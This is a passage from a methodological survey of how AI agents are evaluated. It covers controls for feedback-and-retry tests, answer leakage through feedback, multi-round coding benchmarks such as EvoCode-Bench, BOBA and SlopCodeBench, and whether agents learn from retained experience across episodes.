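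Rontogiannis and colleagues report no unguided retries, so their results don't show how much of the gain for GPT-4o-mini or o4-mini came from the hints. Two of the five models did worse with the hints, even though experts rated a sample of the hints 4.32 out of 5 for quality on average. The researchers attribute GPT-3.5 Turbo's decline partly to its failure to write out the complete solution again after each hint.

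Evaluators can try to keep answers out of the feedback. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes scanning each message and masking any text that reveals the correct answer. *Feedback Friction* (2025) also bars the final answer but allows detailed solution steps, which may leave the model with little to work out.

In tests by Cupiał and colleagues using only Gemma 4 models, giving teachers the answer raised students' final accuracy on Linguini from 19.5% to 46.3%. In a separate check with one student, a model judge classified no more than 5% of any teacher's messages as leaking the solution. But if each message has an independent 5% chance of leaking it, a series of nine messages has a 37% chance of at least one leak. Evaluators should therefore report the share of series with a leak as well as the share of messages.

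Repeating the analysis without the leaking messages also helps. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) did this when comparing types of feedback for learners. Without those messages, two of five differences from ordinary feedback were no longer statistically significant, but the main conclusion held.

### Feedback on research reports

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. It used 50 tasks with expert-written rubrics and ran three models in the same harness. Each agent wrote a first report, then revised it under two separate conditions. In the self-reflection condition, a fixed message asked the agent to reflect on its report and revise it. In the other, a model that had seen the rubric results gave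 advice about the research process, such as which kinds of source to consult. This model was told not to reveal figures or name documents the agent should cite.

The table shows the scores out of 100. The third report followed a second round of process feedback.

| Model | First report | After self-reflection | After process feedback | Third report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
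| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

One round of process feedback raised scores by about 8 to 15 points, while self-reflection barely changed them. After self-reflection, GPT-4.1 met 15.6% of the rubric criteria it had previously failed, but failed 14.7% of those it had previously met. For DeepSeek, the corresponding rates were 26.2% and 16.0%, but it had initially met more criteria than it had failed, so it gained 199 criteria and lost 198.

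An agent that wrote a new report without seeing the old one would also, on average, gain about as many criteria as it lost. The harness repeats the whole search and rewrites the report on every turn, so many of these gains and losses may be variation between runs. A condition in which the agent starts again from the original question would show whether self-reflection had any effect.

The gains after process feedback are harder to attribute to another attempt. Since the evaluators scored each new report rather than keeping the best one, an extra attempt alone shouldn't raise the average. The presentation criteria provide another check, because the feedback didn't cover them. For the three models, the net change in criteria met was 131, 104 and 76 for factual accuracy, but only 6, 1 and −10 for presentation. There were about four times as many factual criteria, which accounts for only part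 of the difference.

The feedback still depended on the rubric, even though it didn't reveal the answers. For a report on detecting deepfakes, the feedback told GPT-4.1 to find the exact titles, legal identifiers and main provisions of relevant laws, and the score rose from 50 to 79. An expert client might give such advice, but someone who commissioned the report because they didn't know the field probably couldn't.

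The third turn did not reliably help. GPT-4.1 gained 219 criteria but lost 281, while DeepSeek gained 197 and lost 123. DeepSeek kept 54% of its citations from the second report and GPT-4.1 kept 27%, which may explain why DeepSeek lost fewer criteria.

Sabharwal and colleagues found that the GPT models' third reports improved mainly on tasks where the second report had scored poorly. They conclude that another turn helps most when there is more left to fix. But low scores tend to rise and high ones to fall in any rerun, as they did on Agents' Last Exam. A rerun without feedback would show how much of the pattern comes from this tendency.

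### Choosing controls

The choice of controls depends on what the evaluator wants to claim, but the following procedure works for most tests with feedback.

1. Write down what the agent will receive after a failure in real use, and who or what will provide it. Make this the main feedback condition. Feedback from someone who knows the rubric or the answer can be an additional condition that shows how much better the agent could do with ideal help.
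2. Generate the first attempts once and use them in every condition. In the independent-retry condition, the agent doesn't see them, but they still count towards its score.
3. Give every condition the same attempt limit, verifier and rule for choosing the final answer. Sample at the temperature planned for real use, because a low one puts independent retries at a disadvantage.
4. Run independent retries and revisions with a bare failure notice. If the claim is that the content of the feedback helps, add a placebo of similar length. If the claim is that an outside critic helps, add self-written feedback. If the critic is a stronger model, also let it solve the tasks alone.
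5. Keep some tests or rubric criteria out of the feedback, and check a sample of complete series for leaks.
6. Compare the conditions task by task, both at equal attempts and at equal cost.

The two comparisons in the last step can favour different methods. *DeFAb* (2026) plans to give its feedback and control conditions one revision each, but warns that equal numbers of calls don't mean equal computation. A revision has a longer prompt and may also need a paid critic.

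Suppose a fresh attempt costs $1 and succeeds 30% of the time, while a revision with feedback costs $2.50, including the critic, and succeeds 45% of the time. An agent that revises once after a failed first attempt solves 1 − 0.7 × 0.55 = 61.5% of tasks, compared with 51% if it retries independently. But revising with feedback brings the average cost to 1 + 0.7 × 2.5 = $2.75 per task. An agent that makes up to four independent attempts, stopping when one passes, would solve 76% of tasks at an average cost of $2.53.

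Evaluators can compare real agents at equal cost by running the independent-retry condition for more attempts than the feedback condition and plotting success against average spending for both. The costs should include the critic, any grader model, and the time of anyone who writes feedback. The published Seq@K costs on CLBench cover only the model under test, so they understate the cost of feedback.

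If an agent never solves a task without the information that feedback would provide, more independent attempts won't help. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7% of 28 CLBench tasks with five independent attempts, and 50% with five attempts that included feedback based on the rubric. Running more independent attempts would show whether they eventually reach 50%, and how many that takes.

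## Testing work that continues over many rounds

A Seq@K series ends when the agent succeeds, but in continuing work the agent then gets another instruction and has to carry it out in the files it left behind. Its early choices make some later changes easy and others hard. It must also keep meeting earlier requirements without being reminded, except those the user has changed their mind about.

*Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt*, a commentary on EvoCode-Bench, describes a multi-round task in which the agent has to write a command-line program that builds software made of several parts. In round 1, if one part fails to build, the program must carry on with the parts that don't depend on it. Round 2 adds the ability to import settings from other files. Round 5 reverses the rule from round 1. After a failure, the program must now start no further parts, mark the remaining ones as cancelled,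 and offer the old behaviour only as an option. The agent has to change how the program runs its builds without breaking the imports or anything else it has added since round 1.

### How EvoCode-Bench works

Shen and colleagues released the benchmark in May 2026. It has 26 tasks and 227 rounds, about nine per task. The agent keeps its files and conversation throughout a task, each round adds tests to those from earlier rounds, and the first failed round ends the attempt. The instructions describe how the program should behave, but not how to write it. When an instruction withdraws an old requirement, the tests check the new behaviour instead.

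An attempt's score is the share of the task's rounds that it passes. MT@4 gives credit for a round if any of the agent's four attempts passes it. Because an attempt stops at its first failure, MT@4 equals the best attempt's score. If four attempts at a ten-round task pass 2, 5, 3 and 5 rounds, MT@4 is 50%, while the average score is 37.5%.

The comparison score, SR (single round), is the share of the 227 rounds that the agent passes in one try. For this score, the agent starts each round from the reference state, which is the code that the reference solution would have left. The table shows six of the 13 agents.

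| Model | SR | MT@4 | Tasks completed in at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 54.0% | 11 of 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 44.0% | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9% | 36.2% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.3% | 9.4% | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 7.9% | 17.3% | 3 |

Opus 4.6 ranks first on SR but third on MT@4. The evidence for this difference in rank is weak, because Opus 4.6 passed only five more single rounds than Opus 4.7 and completed only two fewer tasks. With 26 tasks, an MT@4 score near 50% can have a standard error of almost 10 points.

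MiMo-V2.5-Pro is the only agent whose SR is below its MT@4. Shen and colleagues attribute this mainly to early failures, since 60% of its multi-round failures came in round 1. But early failures lower MT@4 and don't affect SR, so they can't explain why SR is lower. They also suggest that SR rewards extending someone else's code, while MT@4 rewards building one's own. MiMo may struggle with unfamiliar code, but a fault in its single-round runs could produce the same result. It was the only model the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, so that connection would be worth checking for faults.

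### What independent rounds would predict

For the other 12 agents, SR is 22 to 40 points higher than MT@4. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to problems that build up in the agent's workspace. Fail-stop scoring would create a gap even without such problems, because an agent can pass round 9 only if it has passed the first eight.

Suppose an agent passes each round independently with probability $p$. It then passes round $i$ in a given attempt with probability $p^i$, so on a task with $N$ rounds the expected scores are

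$$\text{one attempt: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p^i, \qquad \text{best of four: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p^i)^4\right].$$

Opus 4.6 failed 21.1% of single rounds, so its probability of passing a round is $p = 0.789$. For a nine-round task, the probability model predicts a success rate of 37% for one attempt and 74% for the best of four. The observed best-of-four rate (MT@4) was 44%, so something the probability model leaves out must be lowering the score.

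One possible cause is inheritance, meaning that the agent's own code or its long conversation makes later rounds harder than they would be from the reference state. Another is that the agent fails the same rounds on every attempt. In the extreme case, it always passes 78.9% of the rounds and always fails the rest, so all four attempts stop at the same place and score no better than one. The average score is then 37% if the impossible rounds are scattered at random. The observed 44% could therefore occur without any inherited flaws. The same is true of the results for Opus 4.7, where the two extremes are 33% and 69%, and GPT-5.5, where they are 30% and 64%.

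Round 1 gives some evidence that failures repeat across attempts, because agents inherit nothing from earlier rounds. Of all agent-task combinations, 46.7% passed round 1 in at least one of four attempts and 31.4% passed in all four. If every combination had the same chance of passing and the attempts were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 would have passed all four. Some of this pattern comes from differences between strong and weak agents, but the pattern still makes independence a poor assumption.

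Shen and colleagues support their explanation by reporting that agents could solve 57% of the failed rounds when they started from the reference state. But of those 21,234 rounds, the agents tried and failed only 3,342, one for each attempt that ended in a failure. They never tried the other 84%, which count as failed because the attempt had already stopped. Average SR across the 13 agents is 51%, so one would expect them to solve about half of the rounds they had not reached.

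The fall in pass rates from round to round has a similar problem, because the multi-round figure is cumulative. The share of agent and task combinations that passed fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 21.3% in round 5, while SR stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8. Dividing each round's rate by the one before shows that, of the combinations still running, 78% passed round 2, 74% round 3, 85% round 4 and 93% round 5. The remaining combinations increasingly involve strong agents and easy tasks, so these rates don't prove that inherited code is harmless, but they show no sign of growing damage.

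Repeating the SR test would separate the two causes. An evaluator could run each round several times from the reference state, estimate its success rate, and use the product of those rates in place of $p^i$. The result would be the MT@4 expected from hard rounds alone, and any further shortfall would point to inheritance. With less compute, an evaluator could check whether the four attempts at a task stop at the same round. That is weaker evidence, because a model may make the same bad design choice every time and run into the same trouble later.

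### The same round from different starting code

An even more direct test is to give the agent the same instruction twice, once in its own workspace and once in someone else's. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using 100 sequences of three changes from real Python projects. They tested five coding systems with two models each. For the second and third changes, the agent started once from the developers' code and once from its own, with a fresh conversation each time.

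Over 1,996 pairs, agents completed the new change 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code than from the other starting point (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). Run-to-run noise doesn't explain the loss, because on the first change, where both starting points were identical, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction. In the 68% of pairs where the agent's code already failed tests from an earlier change, the loss was 7.6 points. Where the agent's code passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the new task, agents did 2.7 points better from their own code (interval −0.5 to 6.1). For that last result, success also required the earlier tests to keep passing.

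Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, reached a similar result with longer sequences. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. When all earlier work had passed its tests, agents' success rate on the next request was about 1 percentage point lower starting from their own code than starting from the developers' code. Across 11 models, the success rate with the agents' own code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

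In EvoCode-Bench, an attempt ends when its code fails a round's tests, so every round after the first starts from code that has passed all the tests so far. The only flaws a round can inherit are ones the tests missed, or code that works but is awkward to extend. If such flaws lowered Opus 4.6's success rate by four percentage points in every round, roughly the worst case in the BOBA comparison, the best-of-four prediction would fall from 74% to 65%. For the prediction to fall to 44%, the success rate would have to drop from 79% to about 63% in every round.

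Repeated failure is therefore more likely to be the main cause. BOBA's results show this clearly. On their first attempts, all ten models in the main test completed the same 16% of the chains, and none completed another 16%. If the results were independent, fewer than one chain would be expected in these groups. EvoCode-Bench could still be different because its agents keep one long conversation, which may itself cause mistakes, and its instructions are designed to contradict earlier ones.

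### What happens after a failure

Shen and colleagues considered letting agents continue after a failed round but decided against it. Once the workspace is broken, it is hard to tell whether a later failure comes from the new instruction or from the old damage. Stopping gives each attempt a clear endpoint, the first round in which the program no longer does what it should.

Fail-stop scoring, which ends a run at the first failed round, can't measure recovery. An agent that breaks something in round 2 and would have fixed it in round 3 gets the same score as one that would never have noticed. The agent can also infer from each new instruction that it passed the last round, a check it wouldn't get from people who leave it to work alone.

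BOBA therefore runs all 20 requests whatever happens. Each request starts a new conversation with the current files, and the agent gets no feedback on whether its earlier work passed. Hidden tests still check the code after each request. The main score is the share of chains whose final code passes every test. A strict score also requires that each request succeeded immediately and that nothing broke along the way.

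| Model | Chains correct at the end | Chains correct throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Average of ten models | 51% | 39% |

The difference between the columns is the share of chains that went wrong and then recovered. Fail-stop scoring would have ended all of those chains early.

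Most errors stay in the code, probably because agents rarely notice them. Agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. *FeatureArc* (2026), a Tencent benchmark with 73 tasks of 2 to 10 stages, reports that in the stages after a failure, agents failed to notice the earlier error about 95% of the time.

These errors also make later work harder. In BOBA, Opus 5.5 passed 96.5% of requests when no earlier requests were failing and 78.1% when three or more were. Part of this gap arises because difficult requests tend to follow one another. To control for that, Cuadron and Gupta took the requests that followed a mistake and had agents also attempt them starting from the developers' code. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from that code.

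In a separate condition, the agent received one message after each failed request stating that verification had failed, and could then make one repair. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, although gains for individual models ranged from 1 to 22 points. Restarting in the same code without the message didn't help, so the extra attempt alone can't explain the gain. However, with repairs, the share of chains in which something broke along the way also rose by 3 to 9 points.

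An evaluator can use both rules in one test by running every round and recording where the first failure occurred. The fail-stop score can be calculated from these runs, though they include rounds that a fail-stop test would skip. It matches the score from a separate fail-stop test only if the agent can't tell from the next instruction whether its last round passed.

### Partial success

EvoCode-Bench counts a round as failed if any test fails. *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* reports that agents often passed more than 80% of the individual checks in failed rounds. Strict scoring is reasonable when any broken requirement would stop the user from accepting the work, but it treats a missing feature and a badly formatted error message alike.

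*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems with a total of 196 rounds, which it calls checkpoints. It scores each round at three levels, and the test continues after a failed round. Agents start with an empty folder and keep their files, but not their conversation, from round to round. The instructions leave the internal design entirely to the agent. One problem first asks for a program that searches Python code. Later rounds add JavaScript and C++, then searching by code structure, and the fifth round adds three more languages. An agent that wrote its first version around Python alone has to rework it repeatedly.

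The best agent, with GPT-5.5, passed the core tests, which cover behaviour that the instructions state or show, in 66.8% of the rounds. It passed all the new tests, including those for unusual inputs and error handling, in 28.1% of the rounds, and all the new and old tests in 14.8%. In nearly half of the rounds where it passed all the new tests, it therefore failed an older one. None of the 15 models passed every round of any problem. Models newer than GPT-5.5 were not included and may do better.

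Orlanski and colleagues also measured whether the code itself deteriorated. They give each function a weight that grows with its number of branches and its length:

$$\text{weight} = \text{cyclomatic complexity} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}}.$$

Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, meaning more than 10 independent paths through the function. It rose during 77% of the agents' runs and averaged 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 human-written projects. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded, rose in 75.5% of runs.

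However, messy code did not predict failure. Erosion had a correlation of −0.02 with the next round's pass rate and 0.17 with the next round's cost. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that working agent code is no worse a starting point than the developers' code. Problems of three to eight rounds may be too short for bad structure to cause failures, and bad structure may matter sooner to a person who has to read the code than to an agent.

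Instructions to avoid such code lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict pass rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The drop in pass rate amounts to 11 rounds, so it could partly be noise. An evaluator should report code quality next to the pass rate, since an agent can improve one while making the other worse.

### Users who follow a script

EvoCode-Bench uses a fixed list of messages in place of a user, so an agent can't get a useful answer about what an instruction means or be corrected before the verifier runs. A misunderstanding that a real user would clear up in one sentence therefore ends the attempt. But fixed messages give every agent identical instructions, whereas a simulated user who answered questions would add variation, as it did in the customer-service tests.

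Average scores were about the same whether follow-up instructions were brief or detailed. The average MT@4 was 20.9% on the 16 tasks where the user starts with a detailed request and then sends brief follow-ups, and 20.7% on the six tasks where every round comes with a full specification. The two groups of tasks differ in other ways, so detailed follow-ups may still help.

The average was 50.1% on the remaining four tasks, which keep the requirements in a file that changes as the project develops. The benchmark supplied these files, although the commentary concludes that agents more than doubled their success rate by maintaining a requirements document. Shen and colleagues also caution that four tasks are too few to establish a cause. Giving agents the same task with and without such a file would test directly whether it helps.

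### Release-sized tasks in SWE-EVO

Large tasks can resemble multi-round tests even when they have only one round. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) contains 48 tasks built from the release notes of seven Python projects. The agent receives the old version of the project and a description of everything that changed in the next release. On average, the developers' own changes touched 21 files per task, and 874 tests check the result.

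SWE-EVO tests whether an agent can coordinate a big change. It has one specification and one final check, so the agent never has to return to work it has already delivered or deal with a requirement being withdrawn halfway through. It therefore can't show whether the agent's earlier code would keep working as new requests arrive.

The benchmark measures partial success with a Fix Rate, the share of initially failing tests that the agent's changes fix. A task scores zero if the changes break any test that used to pass. In the SWE-agent harness, GPT-5.4 completed 25.0% of the tasks and had a Fix Rate of 34.0%, so it made progress on some tasks it didn't finish.

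The paper's summary gives 25% as the best result, but its full results table lists GLM-4.7 at 39.6% (19 tasks) in SWE-agent. The same model completed only 4.2% (2 tasks) in another harness, OpenHands, while GPT-5.4 completed 12 tasks in both. Le and colleagues attribute the difference in GLM-4.7's results to the harness. Someone choosing a model for long tasks would need to test it in the harness they plan to use.

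## Testing whether experience improves later performance

An agent can keep its work sound over many rounds without learning anything from them. To test whether it has learned, an evaluator gives it a new task, or the same task again from the start, and checks whether it does better than it would have without the earlier experience.

### What a claim of learning needs

The test needs a sequence of tasks or episodes, but a rising score doesn't prove that experience helped, because the later tasks may be easier. Suppose an agent passes 40% of the first ten tasks and 60% of the last ten. If the same agent goes from 40% to 55% when the evaluator wipes its memory before every task, experience accounts for only 5 of the 20 points.

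The memory-wiped agent should have the same model, harness, tools and task order as the agent that keeps its memory, so that they differ only in what they retain. The two should score about the same on the first task, when neither has anything to remember. A large difference there points to a fault in the set-up. Since a long memory also makes the prompt longer, an evaluator can add a third condition in which the memory holds records of unrelated tasks. Like a placebo in a feedback test, this helps separate the effect of relevant experience from the effect of a longer prompt.

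The evaluator also has to repeat the whole sequence of episodes several times, because a lucky find in the first one can raise every later score.

Finally, the rules of the tasks should be new to the model. The memory-wiped agent has the same training, so comparing against it controls for knowledge that the model uses without prompting. But a record of an earlier task may prompt the model to use knowledge from training that it hadn't applied, such as the expected answer format. That is still a real improvement for someone deploying the agent, although it doesn't show that the agent can learn a new rule.

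### Learning gain and learning slope

Learn2Play Bench, the set of 20 text games with hidden rules, comes close to meeting these conditions. On each turn, the game describes the situation and lists the valid actions, and the agent picks one. The same actions always have the same results. Li and colleagues express each final score as a percentage of a reference score, which is the proven maximum in 14 games. Five harder games last ten episodes and the other 15 last five. The two groups count equally in the overall results.

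Learning gain compares the end of a series with its start. For $T$ episodes with scores $y_1,\dots,y_T$,

$$\text{learning gain} = \text{mean of the last } k \text{ scores} - \text{mean of the first } k \text{ scores}, \qquad k=\min(3,\lfloor T/2\rfloor),$$

so $k$ is 2 for five episodes and 3 for ten. Learning slope is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the scores:

$$\text{learning slope} = \frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)(y_t-\bar y)}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2}.$$

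Suppose an agent scores 20, 30, 45, 50 and 55 over five episodes. The first two scores average 25 and the last two average 52.5, so the learning gain is 27.5 points. The episodes lie −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 steps from the middle episode, so the least-squares slope is (−40 − 30 + 0 + 50 + 110)/10, or 9 points per episode.

Both measures can penalise fast learning. An agent that scores 20 in the first episode and 55 in each of the next four has a gain of 17.5 and a slope of 7, although its average score is 48 instead of 40. The slope also depends on the length of the series. A steady rise from 20 to 56 has a slope of 9 over five episodes and 4 over ten. Evaluators should therefore also report the average score and the full curve.

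### Eleven models on the same games

Li and colleagues ran 11 models in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. The table shows seven of them. The number after ± is the standard deviation between trials.

| Model | Average score | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.0 | 23.0 ± 3.9 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.1 | 23.8 ± 4.0 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | 21.3 ± 3.1 | 5.13 |
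| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2 | 19.8 ± 5.7 | 5.37 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.1 | 25.2 ± 4.5 | 6.30 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.2 | 17.1 ± 3.2 | 4.24 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22.3 | 9.2 ± 3.9 | 1.83 |

Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, while Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest learning gain and the steepest slope. But Qwen's gain was only 2.2 points larger than Opus 5.5's, with a standard error of about 3.4 over three trials, so the difference could easily be luck. Detecting a true difference of that size would take nearly 60 trials per model. The 16-point difference between Qwen and GPT-5 Mini is much larger than the noise.

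Results also depend on the harness. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, Opus 5 had an average score of 62.3 and a gain of 27.1, both higher than those of any model in OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from 41.1 in OpenCode to 54.8 in OpenAI's Codex. The 11-model comparison therefore ranks models within one harness.

It also has no condition in which the agent's memory is wiped, so it can't show how much of each gain came from retained experience. Li and colleagues included this condition in a separate comparison of memory methods.

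### What memory added

That comparison used a simpler harness that calls the model once for each action. One method puts the full records of earlier episodes into the prompt. Reflexion writes short lessons after each episode, and ReasoningBank collects reusable pieces of reasoning. Agent Workflow Memory extracts procedures only from successful episodes. EvoTest rewrites the agent's main prompt and a small program that summarises the game state.

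| Method | Kimi K3, average score | Kimi K3, gain | Opus 5, average score | Opus 5, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Full records | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| EvoTest | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Reflexion | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 40.1 | +8.3 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |

With Kimi K3, full records ranked first on peak score, learning gain and slope, and tied with EvoTest for the best average. With Opus 5, they ranked first on none of these measures, so the Kimi K3 result is not a general reason to prefer full records. An episode with Opus 5 also cost $3.09 with full records, compared with $0.80 without memory.

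An agent without memory can't learn between episodes, so its gains of +0.3 and −5.1 show roughly how far a result can be from zero without learning. The −5.1 is about three standard errors below zero, which is more than chance alone would usually produce. Ten of the games change their characters or layout between episodes. Harder later versions may explain part of the drop, but not all of it, because the agent also lost 4.0 points on the ten games that never change.

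Compared with the same model without memory, full records added about as much to Kimi K3's gain (16.6 points) as to Opus 5's (16.5). They appear to help Kimi K3 more if the no-memory gain isn't subtracted, because Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points with full records and Opus 5 gained 11.4.

With Kimi K3, EvoTest's average score was 16 points above the no-memory agent's, but its gain was only 1.8. EvoTest may have learned most of what it needed in the first episode, or its method of choosing actions may have been better from the start. The first-episode scores would help distinguish these explanations, because EvoTest had no earlier episodes to learn from.

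### New versions of a game, and human players

Li and colleagues also compared learning over ten episodes on changing games with learning on a single repeated version of each game. Claude Sonnet 5's slope was 4.90 when the version stayed the same and 2.23 when it changed. Opus 5's slope dropped less, from 4.10 to 3.51. In one office game, Opus 5 had learned which objects on a boss's desk indicate what that boss likes. It applied this to new bosses in the tenth episode and reached the maximum score of 137. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67.

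Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. The best player in each game had an average peak score of 84.3, higher than any agent's. But the researchers selected these players by their peak scores, whereas an agent's peak score is the average over its three trials. Across all students, the average peak was 43.6 and the learning gain was 10.4. Only one of the 31 agent configurations had a lower peak than the student average. The study shows that some people can outscore agents at unfamiliar games, but not that people generally learn them better.

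Li and colleagues also report that people recovered better from setbacks. After a drop in score, the top three players set a personal best on their next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. However, Li and colleagues had chosen these players for their high peak scores, and the agents' figure includes the agent without memory. The human figure is also based on only 39 drops.

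### The Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu et al., 2026) tested agents on professional work instead of invented games. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, called ladders, each with five levels. In one ladder, a team's chips contain an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes in the newest version, then measures one bug's effects, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review, and writes a notice for customers. Later levels use the list from the first.

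Each agent works through all 120 ladders in one fixed order. Files and application data reset between ladders, but the harness keeps its saved memories and skills. A language model with tools checks each submission against a rubric. Scoring is fail-stop within each ladder, so the agent must meet every criterion to reach the next level.

The researchers gave the exam twice to each of 17 combinations of model and harness. In the first run, the agent could submit once per level. In the second, if a submission failed, the agent was told which category of criteria it had failed and could submit once more.

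| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, feedback and resubmission | Full ladders, one submission | Full ladders, feedback and resubmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 6.7% | 19.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 11.7% | 17.5% |
| Hermes-Agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 27.3% | 4.2% | 13.3% |
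| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Hermes-Agent, Qwen3.8-Max | 25.7% | 26.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The best agent passed 47.7% of the levels and completed 23.3% of the ladders. Across the 17 combinations, giving agents feedback and letting them resubmit raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

These results measure how well agents do long professional tasks, but they don't separate learning from existing skill. The study did not test agents with their memory wiped, and Zhao and colleagues say that measuring the contribution of retained knowledge would take a separate comparison. The study also did not test resubmission without feedback, so some of the 5.3 points may come from having a second try. Each agent went through the sequence only once under each rule.

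The results suggest the noise is not negligible. DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw passed fewer levels when it had a second submission, although a second submission can only turn a failure into a pass. Either the drop was due to chance, or the agent worked differently because it expected another try or because of something it had saved.

Success rates also rise along the ladder. In the second run, the median agent passed level 2 on 55% of the ladders where it had passed level 1, and level 5 on 80% of those where it had passed level 4. This rise isn't clear evidence of learning because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the ladders still running at later levels are mostly ones that suit the agent.

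The existing runs could provide better evidence if an evaluator compared each agent's first submissions at level 1 between the two runs. Every agent attempts level 1 of every ladder, and a resubmission can't affect the first submission on the same level. If the agent learned from feedback on earlier ladders, it should pass more of these first submissions in the second run, and the gap between the runs should widen later in the sequence.

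New runs could also use the exam's option to start a ladder at any level with the necessary files supplied. Comparing an agent that has done the earlier levels with one that has received only their files would show what the experience added. Repeated runs are also affordable, since one run of Opus 5 with feedback cost $721, and three runs with memory and three without would cost roughly $4,300.

The strict rubric adds some uncertainty to the scores. In a check of 732 criteria, the automatic grader disagreed with human graders on 23, or about 3%. Levels have 27 criteria on average, so if these disagreements were independent, more than half of the levels would contain at least one. Agreement on whole levels would be a more useful figure, because the score counts only whole levels.

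### What other tests retain and return

Four other studies refer to learning or experience, but their designs are quite different. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva et al., 2025) turned existing benchmarks into sequences of tasks and compared more than ten memory methods. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai et al., 2025) gave agents hundreds of related database, operating-system and knowledge-graph tasks. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang et al., 2026) had models revise their answer to one problem up to 20 times. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo et al., 2025) compared models with people at word games.

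| Study | Retained | Returned to the agent | Comparison without earlier experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Earlier tasks, answers and results, which some methods edit | Whether the answer was correct | Agents without memory, but not always otherwise identical |
| Zheng and colleagues | Up to 64 recent successful trajectories | Tool output during the task; only successes enter the memory | The same agent with no trajectories |
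| Tu and colleagues | All earlier attempts at the same problem | Nothing, test results, a critique, or whether the answer was correct | A single attempt |
| Wang and colleagues | A strategy that the model writes from earlier games | The game's replies and the result | The same model with no strategy |

The study by Wei and colleagues shows why an agent with retained experience has to be compared with an otherwise identical agent without it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their method ReMem succeeded on 78% of tasks in four simulated environments, and the plain baseline succeeded on 24%. But ReMem also has the model reason before it acts, and ReAct, an older method that does this without storing learned procedures, reached 57%. Retained experience therefore probably accounts for much less than the full 54-point difference. Running ReMem with its memory wiped would show how much it contributes.

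Most of these tasks come from public benchmarks that models may know from training. ReMem's advantage over a simpler use of history was also larger when the tasks were more alike, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.56 for the two models tested. To predict results in another setting, an evaluator should therefore measure how similar the tasks there are.

Zheng and colleagues had a clean no-memory comparison. The small model Llama 3.1 8B solved 19% of the database tasks with no earlier trajectories, 41% with one, and 78% with 64. On operating-system tasks, success rose from 43% with none to 50% with four, then fell to 44% with 64. One trajectory can teach a small model the required format in addition to any database skill. Giving it a correctly formatted but otherwise unrelated example would separate the two effects. Researchers still use Zheng and colleagues' design. For example, *Learning What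 to Remember* (2026), which studies memory under a fixed budget, runs the same three environments one task at a time.

The study by Tu and colleagues tests revision, since nothing carries over to a different problem. Across six sets of problems, models averaged 66.8% when they saw only their earlier attempts, 71.0% with their own critiques, and 79.3% with the best type of feedback. Feedback about correctness can sometimes give away the answer. GPQA Diamond, one of the six sets, has four options per question, so a model told that three of them are incorrect can find the answer by elimination.

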